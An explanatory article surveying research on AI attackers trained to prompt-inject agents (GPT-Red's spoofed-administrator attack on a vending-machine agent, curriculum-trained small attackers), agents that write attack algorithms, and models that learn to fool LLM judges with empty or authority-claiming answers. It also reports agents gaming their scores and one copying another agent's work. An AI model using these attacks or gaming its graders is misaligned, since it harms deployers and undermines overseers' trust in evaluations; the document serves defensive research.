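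OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live system. Andon Labs had installed an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, where an agent talked to customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised in a simulation. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent: it cut an expensive item to the minimum price of $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. The successful message included false details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. This was an authorised test on one agent, after practice on a close copy, so it is weak evidence of how often an outsider would succeed. It does show that an attack developed entirely in simulation can work on a deployed agent.

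In other training scenarios, GPT-Red could call an image generator and had to submit a picture as its attack. One result was a realistic coffee-shop receipt containing a fraudulent web address. The language model planned the attack and the image model drew it, for a target that reads both text and images.

### What training against GPT-Red achieved

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It had used earlier versions of the attacker on each production model since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. The company also says that general ability did not suffer and that Sol does not resist the attacks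 by refusing legitimate requests.

OpenAI uses "direct injection" to mean a message in the chat itself that tries to override instructions of higher priority, such as a developer's order never to reveal a PIN. The attacks in the competition, and the ones that matter most for agents, are indirect injections, which sit in an email, web page or file that the agent reads while working for someone else. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 when it was tested on the competition's scenarios again and was free to query its target. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives about 3.8% for what OpenAI called "stronger" injections and points out that a sizeable number would get through in hundreds or thousands of attempts. The test left out safeguards that surround the model in real products, so an attacker might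 do worse in practice.

GPT-5.6 did worse on harder tests. The researchers ranked some of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept whole datasets, and all tasks in which an agent writes code, out of training. Across these tests GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. It had improved against kinds of attack it had not seen in training, but it still failed far more often than once in 2,000. The model made no genuine errors on the attacks that people had written for the original competition.

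All of these figures come from OpenAI, mostly from its own test environments. The company keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent real attackers from using its capabilities, so outside researchers cannot rerun the tests with it.

### When every attempt fails

GPT-Red started from a frontier model, and its opponents included older defenders that it could beat. Yin and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a public four-billion-parameter model, and set out to attack models that block almost every attack, mainly GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Terra as a capable lower-cost option beside the flagship Sol, and Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient of the three.

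Their learning algorithm comes from *PISmith* (2026), earlier work by some of the same researchers. For each test case the attacker writes a group of K injections and each receives its reward, r₁ to r_K. The algorithm then compares every reward with the average of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the average and σ the standard deviation (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). A positive Aᵢ makes the attacker more likely to write that text again and a negative one makes it less likely. If one injection in ten works, r̄ is 0.1 and σ is 0.3, so the success scores +3 and each failure about −0.33. If all ten fail, every reward equals the average and every score is zero. The attacker then has no success to learn from. A group in which all ten succeed is equally useless.

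Suppose a single injection has probability s of working on a given case. The chance that a group contains at least one success and at least one failure is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

The first subtracted term is the chance that every attempt in a group fails, and the second is the chance that every attempt succeeds. When groups have ten attempts and s is 10%, about 65% of groups are informative. When s is 0.1%, only about 1% are, and as s approaches zero, the attacker can use up its query budget without finding a success to learn from.

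When few injections succeed, PISmith pushes the attacker towards more varied writing and multiplies the credit for the ones that work. In its original tests against GPT-5-nano, 95% of single attempts succeeded, compared with 11% for the basic group method. Neither technique helps when no injections work. PISmith's success rate was 0% when it was trained directly against Luna or Terra. RL-Hammer, an earlier method that trains on an easy target and the hard one together, also reached 0%.

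### Climbing from weaker targets to stronger ones

Yin and colleagues change only the target model, keeping the tasks, the algorithm and the attacking model the same. The attacker trains against a weaker model first, then continues training against a stronger one. Before each stage, the researchers freeze the attacker and test it on the candidate target. If it succeeds even occasionally, training can continue against that target. Otherwise, they need another target of intermediate strength first.

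They tested the result on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases in which agents shop, manage code on GitHub or handle everyday errands. The table gives two attack success rates (ASR). ASR@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, and ASR@10 is the share of cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

| Targets used in training, in order | Tested on | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
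| Luna | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The choice of weak starting target matters. The attacker that trained on GPT-4o-mini often beat that model but learned almost nothing useful against Luna. A case study of one task suggests that this attacker failed because it wrote emphatic orders that openly cancelled the user's request, a tactic that robust models have learned to reject. The attackers that started with GPT-5-nano left the user's request in place and presented the malicious action as part of the same job.

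A low initial success rate against Terra was enough for further training to improve the attacker. When it had trained only on GPT-5-nano, the attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. After the Luna stage, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts and at least once on 11 of 180 cases (6.1%). Training from that point raised ASR@10 on the full benchmark to 45.0%.

The researchers trained the attacker on the GitHub cases and then tested it on all three domains, so the overall figures include cases used in training. Against Terra, ASR@10 was 58.3% on GitHub, 45.0% on errands and 31.7% on shopping, so the attack also worked on new tasks, though less often. On AgentDojo, a separate benchmark, the same attacker reached 29.9%. Making Terra reason for longer reduced ASR@10 on AgentDyn only slightly, from 48.4% at the low setting to 43.6% at the high one.

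They then tried the attacker on six models it had never trained against. It wrote new injections for every case, so this is attacker transfer rather than reuse of a fixed text, which is discussed later.

| Unseen target | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
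| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

Before training, the same four-billion-parameter model scored zero on five of the six targets and 0.2% on Muse-Spark-1.2. AgentDyn's standard attack, a fixed template, scored zero on every target except the SecOPD model, where it scored 3.6%. A developer who tested only with the template would have concluded that five of the six models were immune.

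SecOPD is a training method meant to resist attackers that adapt, so 87.1% is a poor result for it. But the comparison has no figure for the same Qwen model without SecOPD, so SecOPD may still have blocked some attacks that would otherwise have worked.

Attackers can also improve a partly successful attack with little effort. When the researchers continued training their attacker against Muse-Spark-1.2, ASR@10 on that model rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. The improved attacker then reached 73.9% on Muse-Spark-1.3 with no further training, although Meta had reported that the newer version resisted injections better. An attacker trained against one version of a model may therefore need little further training to succeed against a patched version.

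### Why the two sets of figures do not conflict

OpenAI's failure rate of 0.05% and Yin and colleagues' success rate of 93.8% are for the same family of models but measure different things. OpenAI's figure is for direct injections against Sol in its own environments, while Yin and colleagues trained against Luna and Terra and measured indirect injections on a public benchmark. OpenAI averages over attempts, whereas ASR@10 allows the attacker ten attempts at each case, which alone raises the figure for Terra from 18.3% to 45.0%. The 84% against GPT-5.1 is also hard to interpret, because the announcement describes it as a share of scenarios and the paper describes the same comparison as an average attack success rate.

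The two papers' most comparable results are for indirect injection against Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model. The attacker trained on Terra succeeded in 2.9% of single attempts, with an ASR@10 of 7.3%, and OpenAI reports a success rate below 4% for GPT-Red. The similarity means little because one figure comes from a small model that had never trained against Sol, and the other from a very large one that could query its target and revise its attacks.

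The two papers differ most importantly in how the attacker relates to the target. OpenAI measured GPT-5.6 against the attacker whose output had helped to train it. Yin and colleagues built a new attacker after the target models were finished and trained it to beat them. KataGo's defences likewise held against known attacks but failed against a newly trained adversary. The two papers suggest that training against one attacker, even a powerful and varied one, mainly protects against that attacker and others like it. A low failure rate against that attacker is therefore weak evidence of safety against a new one.

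The evidence for this is still indirect. Luna and Terra are cheaper models and may be easier to fool than Sol regardless of how they were trained. The clearest test would be to continue training the small attacker against Sol. The researchers did not have the budget for this, but they note that the attacker's 7.3% success rate against Sol is slightly above the 6.1% from which it improved rapidly when trained against Terra.

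OpenAI's training may also have made attacks harder in a way that these success rates don't show. Fixed templates and untrained attackers failed against GPT-5.6, and a successful attack took a carefully ordered series of targets and many paid queries. Attackers needed less than this before, though a small academic team could still afford it for two of the three models.

### Whether stronger models make stronger attackers

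*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the specific figures are out of date. The researchers first removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals would not distort the comparison. The attackers then wrote jailbreaks using four existing methods, including PAIR and TAP, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

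Better models made better attackers. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Better models were also harder to attack, and success fell quickly once the target scored higher than the attacker. The researchers describe this with a capability gap,

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

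for an attacker that scores a and a target that scores t. Their typical curve is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 · δ − 0.79

When the attacker and target score the same, δ is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. Against a target that scores 85%, its δ is about −1.25 and its predicted success rate is 5%.

Multiple-choice test scores in psychology and other social sciences predicted an attacker's success better than scores in science and mathematics, which fits the idea that these jailbreaks work by persuasion. This is a correlation, and the tests do not measure persuasiveness directly. Safety training could also outweigh general ability. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, although later Llama models did not.

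On this curve, a fixed attacker such as a human tester becomes less effective as targets improve. Panfilov and colleagues warned that the curve might not hold for models trained specifically to attack, and the 2026 results support that warning. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5 and outperformed it as an attacker, so the special training added skill that general ability had not supplied. More strikingly, the four-billion-parameter Qwen model went from no successes against Terra to an ASR@10 of 45.0% after such training. These results do not refute the 2025 curve, because it describes jailbreaks and they concern prompt injection. But they do show that a developer cannot rule out an attacker because the underlying model is small or scores badly on general tests.

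### Agents that write attack algorithms

A language model can also write a program that finds the attack text by numerical optimisation. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI coding agents more than 30 published attack algorithms, the results of each and a script for scoring new ones. The agents repeatedly proposed an algorithm, tested it and used the result to design the next.

These algorithms search for a short string of tokens x, the pieces of text that a language model reads, which makes the target produce a chosen output t₁ … t_T. They minimise

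L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | prompt containing x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The loss is low when the target assigns a high probability to every piece of the chosen output. Nearly all the methods need white-box access, so they cannot run directly on a closed commercial model.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, the best new algorithm got up to 80% past the filter, compared with 47.5% for the best published one. The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The new algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning. In that test, the attacks only had to make the model print one fixed word, which is much easier than getting an agent to leak a file.

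The agents had developed the second set of algorithms on three smaller, unrelated models, trying to force them to output random strings. The algorithms then worked on a larger model that had been trained to resist prompt injections. At test time they used the larger model's weights to search for new attack text, so only the search method carried over from the smaller models.

Most of the progress came from combining parts of published algorithms and adjusting their settings, and *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new method. The agents also depended on the library of algorithms they were given. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with one basic algorithm and internet access, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. Even so, the recombined algorithms beat every published method in these tests. The researchers argue that anyone who claims a defence works should first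 show that it survives this kind of automated search.

The agents needed supervision because they found ways to improve their scores without improving their attacks. In one run, after about 95 versions, Claude began to exceed the length limit on the attack string, try many random seeds and start each search from the previous best answer. The reported loss fell sharply, but the gains did not carry over to the held-out test. In another run, a GPT-5.5 agent looked up the solutions of a Claude agent working on the same machines and tried to build on them. The researchers had to stop it and restart from an earlier point.

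## Models that learn to fool the systems that grade them

OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for breaking its targets. A model whose developers only want good answers can also learn to fool another AI system, if that system grades its answers.

Developers often cannot check a model's answers with a fixed rule. An essay has no answer key, for example, and the same mathematical result can be written in many ways. Developers instead use another language model, called a judge, to grade the answers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys deliberate attacks on judges, such as instructions planted in an answer to make the judge prefer it. A model can also learn to fool its judge during training, without an attacker.

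To see why, write the judge's score for an answer y as

s(y) = q(y) + e(y)

where q(y) is the answer's true quality and e(y) is the judge's error. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and it treats an increase in e exactly like an equal increase in q. If better answers are hard to find and overrated ones are easy to find, the model will drift towards the overrated ones. It needs no knowledge of the judge for this to happen. The trained model is then the generator, the judge is the downstream system, and ordinary training does the searching that an attacker would otherwise have to set up.

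### A rising score and falling quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this effect. It used models from the GPT-3 family to study reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers instead. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

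They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, has the model write n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

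reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. In both cases the gold score rises at first and later falls, while the proxy's score keeps climbing. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting value at d = α/β, twice as far out. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, and the prediction held.

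The fall is informative because random error alone would not cause it. Suppose the proxy's error were independent of quality and both were normally distributed. Choosing answers by proxy score would then partly select for lucky errors, but the expected quality would still go up whenever the proxy score did, by the fraction

Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e))

If the two variances were equal, half of every gain in the proxy score would be real. The gold score eventually dropped, so the proxies' errors must have broken those assumptions or had some other structure that optimisation could exploit.

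Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve gold scores, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, in practice the training reward keeps rising while results on separate tests peak and then decline. The symptoms include long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful.

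Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons in the data, K is the KL divergence allowed, σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation cannot raise the limit and may do harm. Extra data helps very slowly. To double the limit set by the data, a developer has to raise the number of relevant comparisons to about its fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, this square-root-of-a-logarithm rule explained 97% to 99%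 of the variation.

Like Gao and colleagues, they treated the gold model as correct by definition, so neither experiment measures how far it departs from what people want.

### What one wrong approval does

Many newer judges receive a question, a reference answer and the trained model's answer, and decide whether the two answers match. A yes gives the model a reward of 1 and a no gives it 0. GRPO, a common training algorithm, then calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with those of its group, using the same formula that PISmith uses for its attackers.

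Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard problem. Seven are real attempts that reach the wrong result, and the eighth is empty. The judge correctly rejects the seven but accepts the empty one. The average reward is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331, which gives these advantages:

empty answer: (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ 2.65

each real attempt: (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38

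(Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives 2.47 instead of 2.65.) The update makes empty answers more likely and real attempts less likely, including any attempt that was wrong because of a single slip. The model is then a little more likely to leave the next hard problem blank, and the judge may make the same mistake again.

The same mistake has less effect on an easy problem. If six of the eight answers are correct, one is wrong and the judge accepts an empty one, seven answers earn a reward and the empty one's advantage is only 0.38. Once all eight answers are empty and the judge accepts them all, every advantage is zero, so training on that group doesn't push the model back towards solving the problem.

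### Judges that accept almost nothing as an answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this failure when one of their training runs collapsed. The trained model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. It had learned to write only the stock phrases that introduce a worked solution, and the judge, an open model called Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept approving them.

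A model in training had exposed the flaw, but the researchers chose the inputs for the wider test by hand. They used ten near-empty answers, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and short opening phrases in four languages. Each served as the entire answer to every problem in five test sets, and the judges were given the reference answer. The table shows the false-positive rate, the share of these worthless answers that the judge accepted.

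| Judge | Average over all strings and test sets | Worst string and test set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Most of these models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but some of the patterns are still useful. Larger judges were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model accepted the fewest empty answers, but its verdicts barely agreed with any others. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had good agreement and a fairly low error rate, but the error rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

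Having the judge reason first and then taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate for the 72-billion-parameter model from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for the 7-billion-parameter model from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question, so that the judge saw only the two answers, worked much better on mathematics, cutting the larger model's rate from 87.6% to zero on a set of grade-school problems. On open-ended questions, the larger model's rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need the question to grade those answers at all.

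Zhao and colleagues also trained two judges to reject worthless answers. They added 20,000 new examples to an existing collection of 160,000 graded answers. To make each new example, they had GPT-4o-mini write a worked solution, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it wrong. None of the ten test strings appeared among the new examples. The smaller judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted 0.1% of the worthless answers on average and 2.9% in the worst case.

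Most of that improvement came from the original collection. The same base model accepted 12.6% with no special training and 1.1% after training on the 160,000 examples alone. The additional 20,000 examples mainly removed the worst cases, which had reached 11.5%. The repair did not noticeably harm the judge's ordinary grading. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, compared with 0.91 without the new examples, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

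### Searching a judge for its own errors

Ten hand-picked strings cannot show how many others would work. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, had language models generate the candidates. Their method follows a judge model's own predictions of what text is likely to appear where an answer should be, for up to seven tokens, and tests each result as an answer. It reads the verdict from

F = z_no − z_yes

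the difference between the judge's raw scores for "no" and "yes". A candidate succeeds if it turns F negative for a problem on which the judge had correctly rejected a wrong answer. The method uses no gradients and no handwritten examples. Optimisers that do use gradients tend to find strings that no language model would write in normal use. These candidates are probable text, so a model could plausibly produce them during training.

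Across six general-purpose judges and four problem sets, the false-positive rate exceeded 90% in 22 of the 24 combinations. These rates are upper bounds, because a problem counts as a failure if any string in the pool fools the judge on it. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the pool held 936 strings and the rate was 99.85%. The best single string fooled the judge on 32.7% of the problems, and the best ten together fooled it on 61.5%.

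In these tests, the strings also replaced the whole answer. When Li and colleagues instead appended them to a wrong solution, the rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge, 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. Some judges were still vulnerable without pooling. One everyday word, submitted as the whole answer, fooled Qwen3-30B on between 50% and 87% of problems, depending on the problem set.

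Master-RM, the repaired judge from 2025, accepted almost none of the original ten strings when Li and colleagues tried them again, but the larger new pool fooled it on 2.3% to 9.6% of problems. Its training had generalised well, though not completely, beyond the examples it contained. None of the same strings fooled it when they came at the end of a wrong solution.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned judges on a mix of strings from their search and correct answers, to make the judges harder to fool. For Qwen3-30B, the false-positive rate on strings discovered with other model families fell from 98.3% to 0.4%, and the judge still accepted nearly all correct answers. A new search on two other models, with a different random seed, produced 3,954 new strings, which fooled the fine-tuned judge on about 10% of problems.

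The choice of training strings mattered more than their number. The researchers sorted the strings into nine kinds and repaired Omni-Judge with ten strings that covered all nine, which cut its false-positive rate on unseen strings from 30.4% to 4.0%. Using the ten strings that had worked on the most problems raised the rate to 98.2%. Each repair was run only once, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain, but a repair can evidently make a judge worse when its examples are too alike.

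### Loopholes that training reaches

These tests show that the judge accepts certain worthless answers when somebody submits them. A model can learn to exploit this loophole during training only if it produces such an answer itself, so Li and colleagues separately tested whether a model would find the loopholes unaided. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 500 MATH problems, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, and never showed the model any of the discovered strings. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly approved at least 200 of the model's 8,000 answers.

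Five of ten runs collapsed, and so did three of ten on the grade-school problems. None of the 20 runs with the repaired judge collapsed. In the 20 runs with the unrepaired judge, the small model mostly used the simplest loophole available, and 88% of the wrongly approved answers were completely empty. A model with seven billion parameters solved more problems and exploited the judge less, with 96 to 191 wrong approvals in each of three runs.

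Results for two specialised judges in the same paper show that testing a judge with a pool of prepared strings can be a poor predictor of what happens in training. The pool fooled Omni-Judge on over 96% of problems in three of the four sets, yet the small model trained against Omni-Judge did not collapse. Most of the successful strings imitated the hidden markers that separate speakers in a chat, and the model never wrote such strings. The pool fooled General-Verifier on at most 3.8% of problems in any set, but all five training runs against that judge collapsed, with about half the answers wrongly approved. When a solution broke off before reaching a result, General-Verifier supplied one in its own reasoning and then marked the solution correct. The pool could not have revealed this flaw because its strings were at most seven tokens long.

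Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this distinction into a prediction. They define a loophole's exposure as

exposure = N · p · f

where N is the number of answers the model writes per training step, p is the share of its answers that show the pattern before training begins, and f is the share of such answers that the judge accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per step. A pattern that the judge always accepts but the model never produces has an exposure of zero.

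The researchers studied 14 known patterns, such as lone symbols and bare claims that the answer is correct, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and seven judges. On its own, the model almost never produced these patterns, which appeared in only 19 of 174,760 answers. With 256 answers per step, the total exposure would be below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every answer that fitted a pattern, and in three runs from this starting point no loophole became established within 300 steps. The researchers therefore used fine-tuning to plant the patterns in different amounts before the reinforcement learning started. They recorded every exposure score in advance.

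A loophole took hold in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted patterns. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six, and the pattern that the model produced most often came first in only two.

In one later run, the model claimed special authority for its answer in 2.13% of cases, and the judge accepted 61% of those claims, for an exposure of 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3. The model asserted that its answer was correct and promised a proof in 0.59% of cases, and the judge accepted 90% of those, for an exposure of about 1.4. The first pattern took hold by step 60, even though the judge accepted the second more readily. In a repeat of this run, the second pattern appeared shortly afterwards and eventually replaced the first. Exposure at the start predicts which loophole a model will exploit first, but a pattern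 that the judge accepts more readily can take over later.

Models learned to exploit loopholes only on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and not on easier ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Much of this difference comes from how advantages are calculated within each group of answers, which gave a wrongly accepted answer about 2.6 times the advantage on the hard problems. The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

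A judge's accuracy on normal answers was a poor guide to whether models would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier graded normal answers more accurately than the model it was built from (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems, models exploited it in all three runs and the original model in only one. Newer judges vary in how easily they are fooled. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone bracket as the right answer to 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of the 14 test strings on more than 1.5% of problems. Both models were released in 2026.

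The two training studies seem to conflict on whether a model will find a loophole without help. Li and colleagues saw this happen in eight of 20 runs, while Lyu and colleagues never saw it unless they planted the patterns first. Li and colleagues' model was a third the size of the other and trained for longer at a much higher learning rate, which may have made it more likely to drift into empty answers. Neither study shows how often larger models find loopholes in general, and those models might also produce exploits outside the 14 known patterns.

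### A corrupted model or a false result

Exploiting a loophole in the judge during training damages the model being trained. In the worst of Li and colleagues' runs on grade-school problems, the judge approved about three quarters of the model's 8,000 answers, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the run was successful. But 5,629 of the approved answers were wrong, and only 7.3% were correct. By the end of the run, the model's answers were empty. Across all ten runs on those problems, average accuracy was 6.2% with the original judge and 12.8% with the repaired one, according to a rough automatic check against the known answers.

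A flaw in a judge can corrupt an evaluation even if no model finds it during training, because anyone can submit a worthless answer that exploits it. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a system that returned a blank space for every MATH problem would have scored 57.7% with Claude 4 Sonnet as the grader. They also cite earlier work in which models that output nonsense strings scored high on several judge-graded benchmarks. A company that chose a model by such a score could deploy one that cannot do the task.

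The judges in these experiments made errors on mathematics and general reasoning questions, so none of the errors was catastrophic. The same error would do more harm, and be harder to notice, if the judge were deciding whether an agent's plan to delete files was safe. Both training studies could detect false approvals because the researchers checked the models' answers against known ones, separately from the reward. Plans and essays rarely have known answers, so developers would have to rely on human spot checks or indirect signs, such as the sudden drop in answer length in the collapsed runs.

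## Why an attack on one model can work on another

The strings that Li, Wu and Liu found using other model families also fooled the Qwen3-30B judge. This transfer is surprising because separately trained networks have different weights, and nothing obvious forces them to make the same mistakes.

Most experiments on why attacks transfer use inputs made by numerical optimisation. Inputs from a generative model reach the target in the same way, as ordinary images or text, so explanations based on the input should apply to them too. This is an inference, because the experiments did not test generated inputs separately.

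### Overlapping directions of error

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to models' near-linear behaviour, but their fast gradient sign method changes an image in only one direction. If no other direction worked, an attack would transfer only when that direction was nearly the same for both models. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, therefore counted how many separate directions fool a model.

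Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A small step along g raises the loss the most, and a step of the same length at an angle to g raises it by only a fraction α as much. If that fraction is enough to fool the model, the largest possible number of mutually perpendicular directions that work is

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

where d is the number of inputs. The limit comes from Pythagoras's theorem. The squared cosines between g and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so k directions that each have a cosine of α require kα² ≤ 1. If 15% of the maximum effect is enough, there are 44 such directions. If the attack needs half the maximum effect, there are only four.

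Tramèr and colleagues first tried this on two small, fully connected networks that read handwritten digits. They found an average of 44 perpendicular changes per digit that fooled the first network, and about 25 of these also fooled the second. The paper's headline figure of 25 dimensions describes only this pair of simple networks. Random combinations of the changes fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. With two convolutional networks, only about two of the 15 changes that fooled the first also fooled the second, although random combinations still fooled the second 63% of the time.

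They also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries, the sets of points where a classifier's answer changes. Along the direction of an attack, reaching the first network's boundary took a change of length 1.64 on average, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 away from it. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap was 0.63. The attacks had a length of 5, so they were usually long enough to cross both boundaries.

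An attack can transfer even without a surrogate model. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the images of 3s and the images of 7s, then shifted each digit in the direction from its own average to the other digit's average. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. They calculated this direction from the data alone, so models of different designs can share a weakness by learning from the same examples.

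Attacks can also fail to transfer between two fragile models. On the original 3s and 7s, attacks transferred more than 60% of the time between a linear model and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pixel values. The researchers then altered two pixels in the centre of every image so that they had opposite signs in a 3 and matching signs in a 7. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit, but only the quadratic model could use it. Ordinary attacks still fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other model. An attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both. Attacks therefore transfer only when both models are fragile and rely on some of the same information.

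### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that models share the "non-robust features" that Sato and colleagues later suspected in generated stop signs. In their definition, a feature f is any function that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

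E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps a model predict the correct label, but a small change to the input can reverse what it predicts. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it doesn't favor the visible shape of an ear over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well. Two networks trained on similar photographs are therefore likely to learn some of the same faint patterns, and an attack that reverses those patterns should fool both.

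To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person. They used an optimiser to change each photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored it under that label. A picture that people see as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier only on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time when the wrong labels had been chosen at random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

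In a stricter version, each class was always labeled as one particular wrong class, so all dogs might become cats. A classifier that learned from the visible animals would then call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The new classifier scored 43.7%, which means the small changes contained patterns that also help classify ordinary photographs.

The researchers linked this result to transfer by training five network designs on the stricter set. The better a design then scored on ordinary photographs, the more often attacks made on the original network fooled normally trained networks of that design. The correlation covers only five designs, but it is what we would expect if attacks transfer because networks learn the same patterns.

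Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that some adversarial examples contain no such patterns. He built them by minimising

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where t is the attacker's label and y the correct one. The first term makes the target f give the wrong label, while the second keeps ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀ correct. He then repeated the stricter mislabelling experiment with both kinds of attack.

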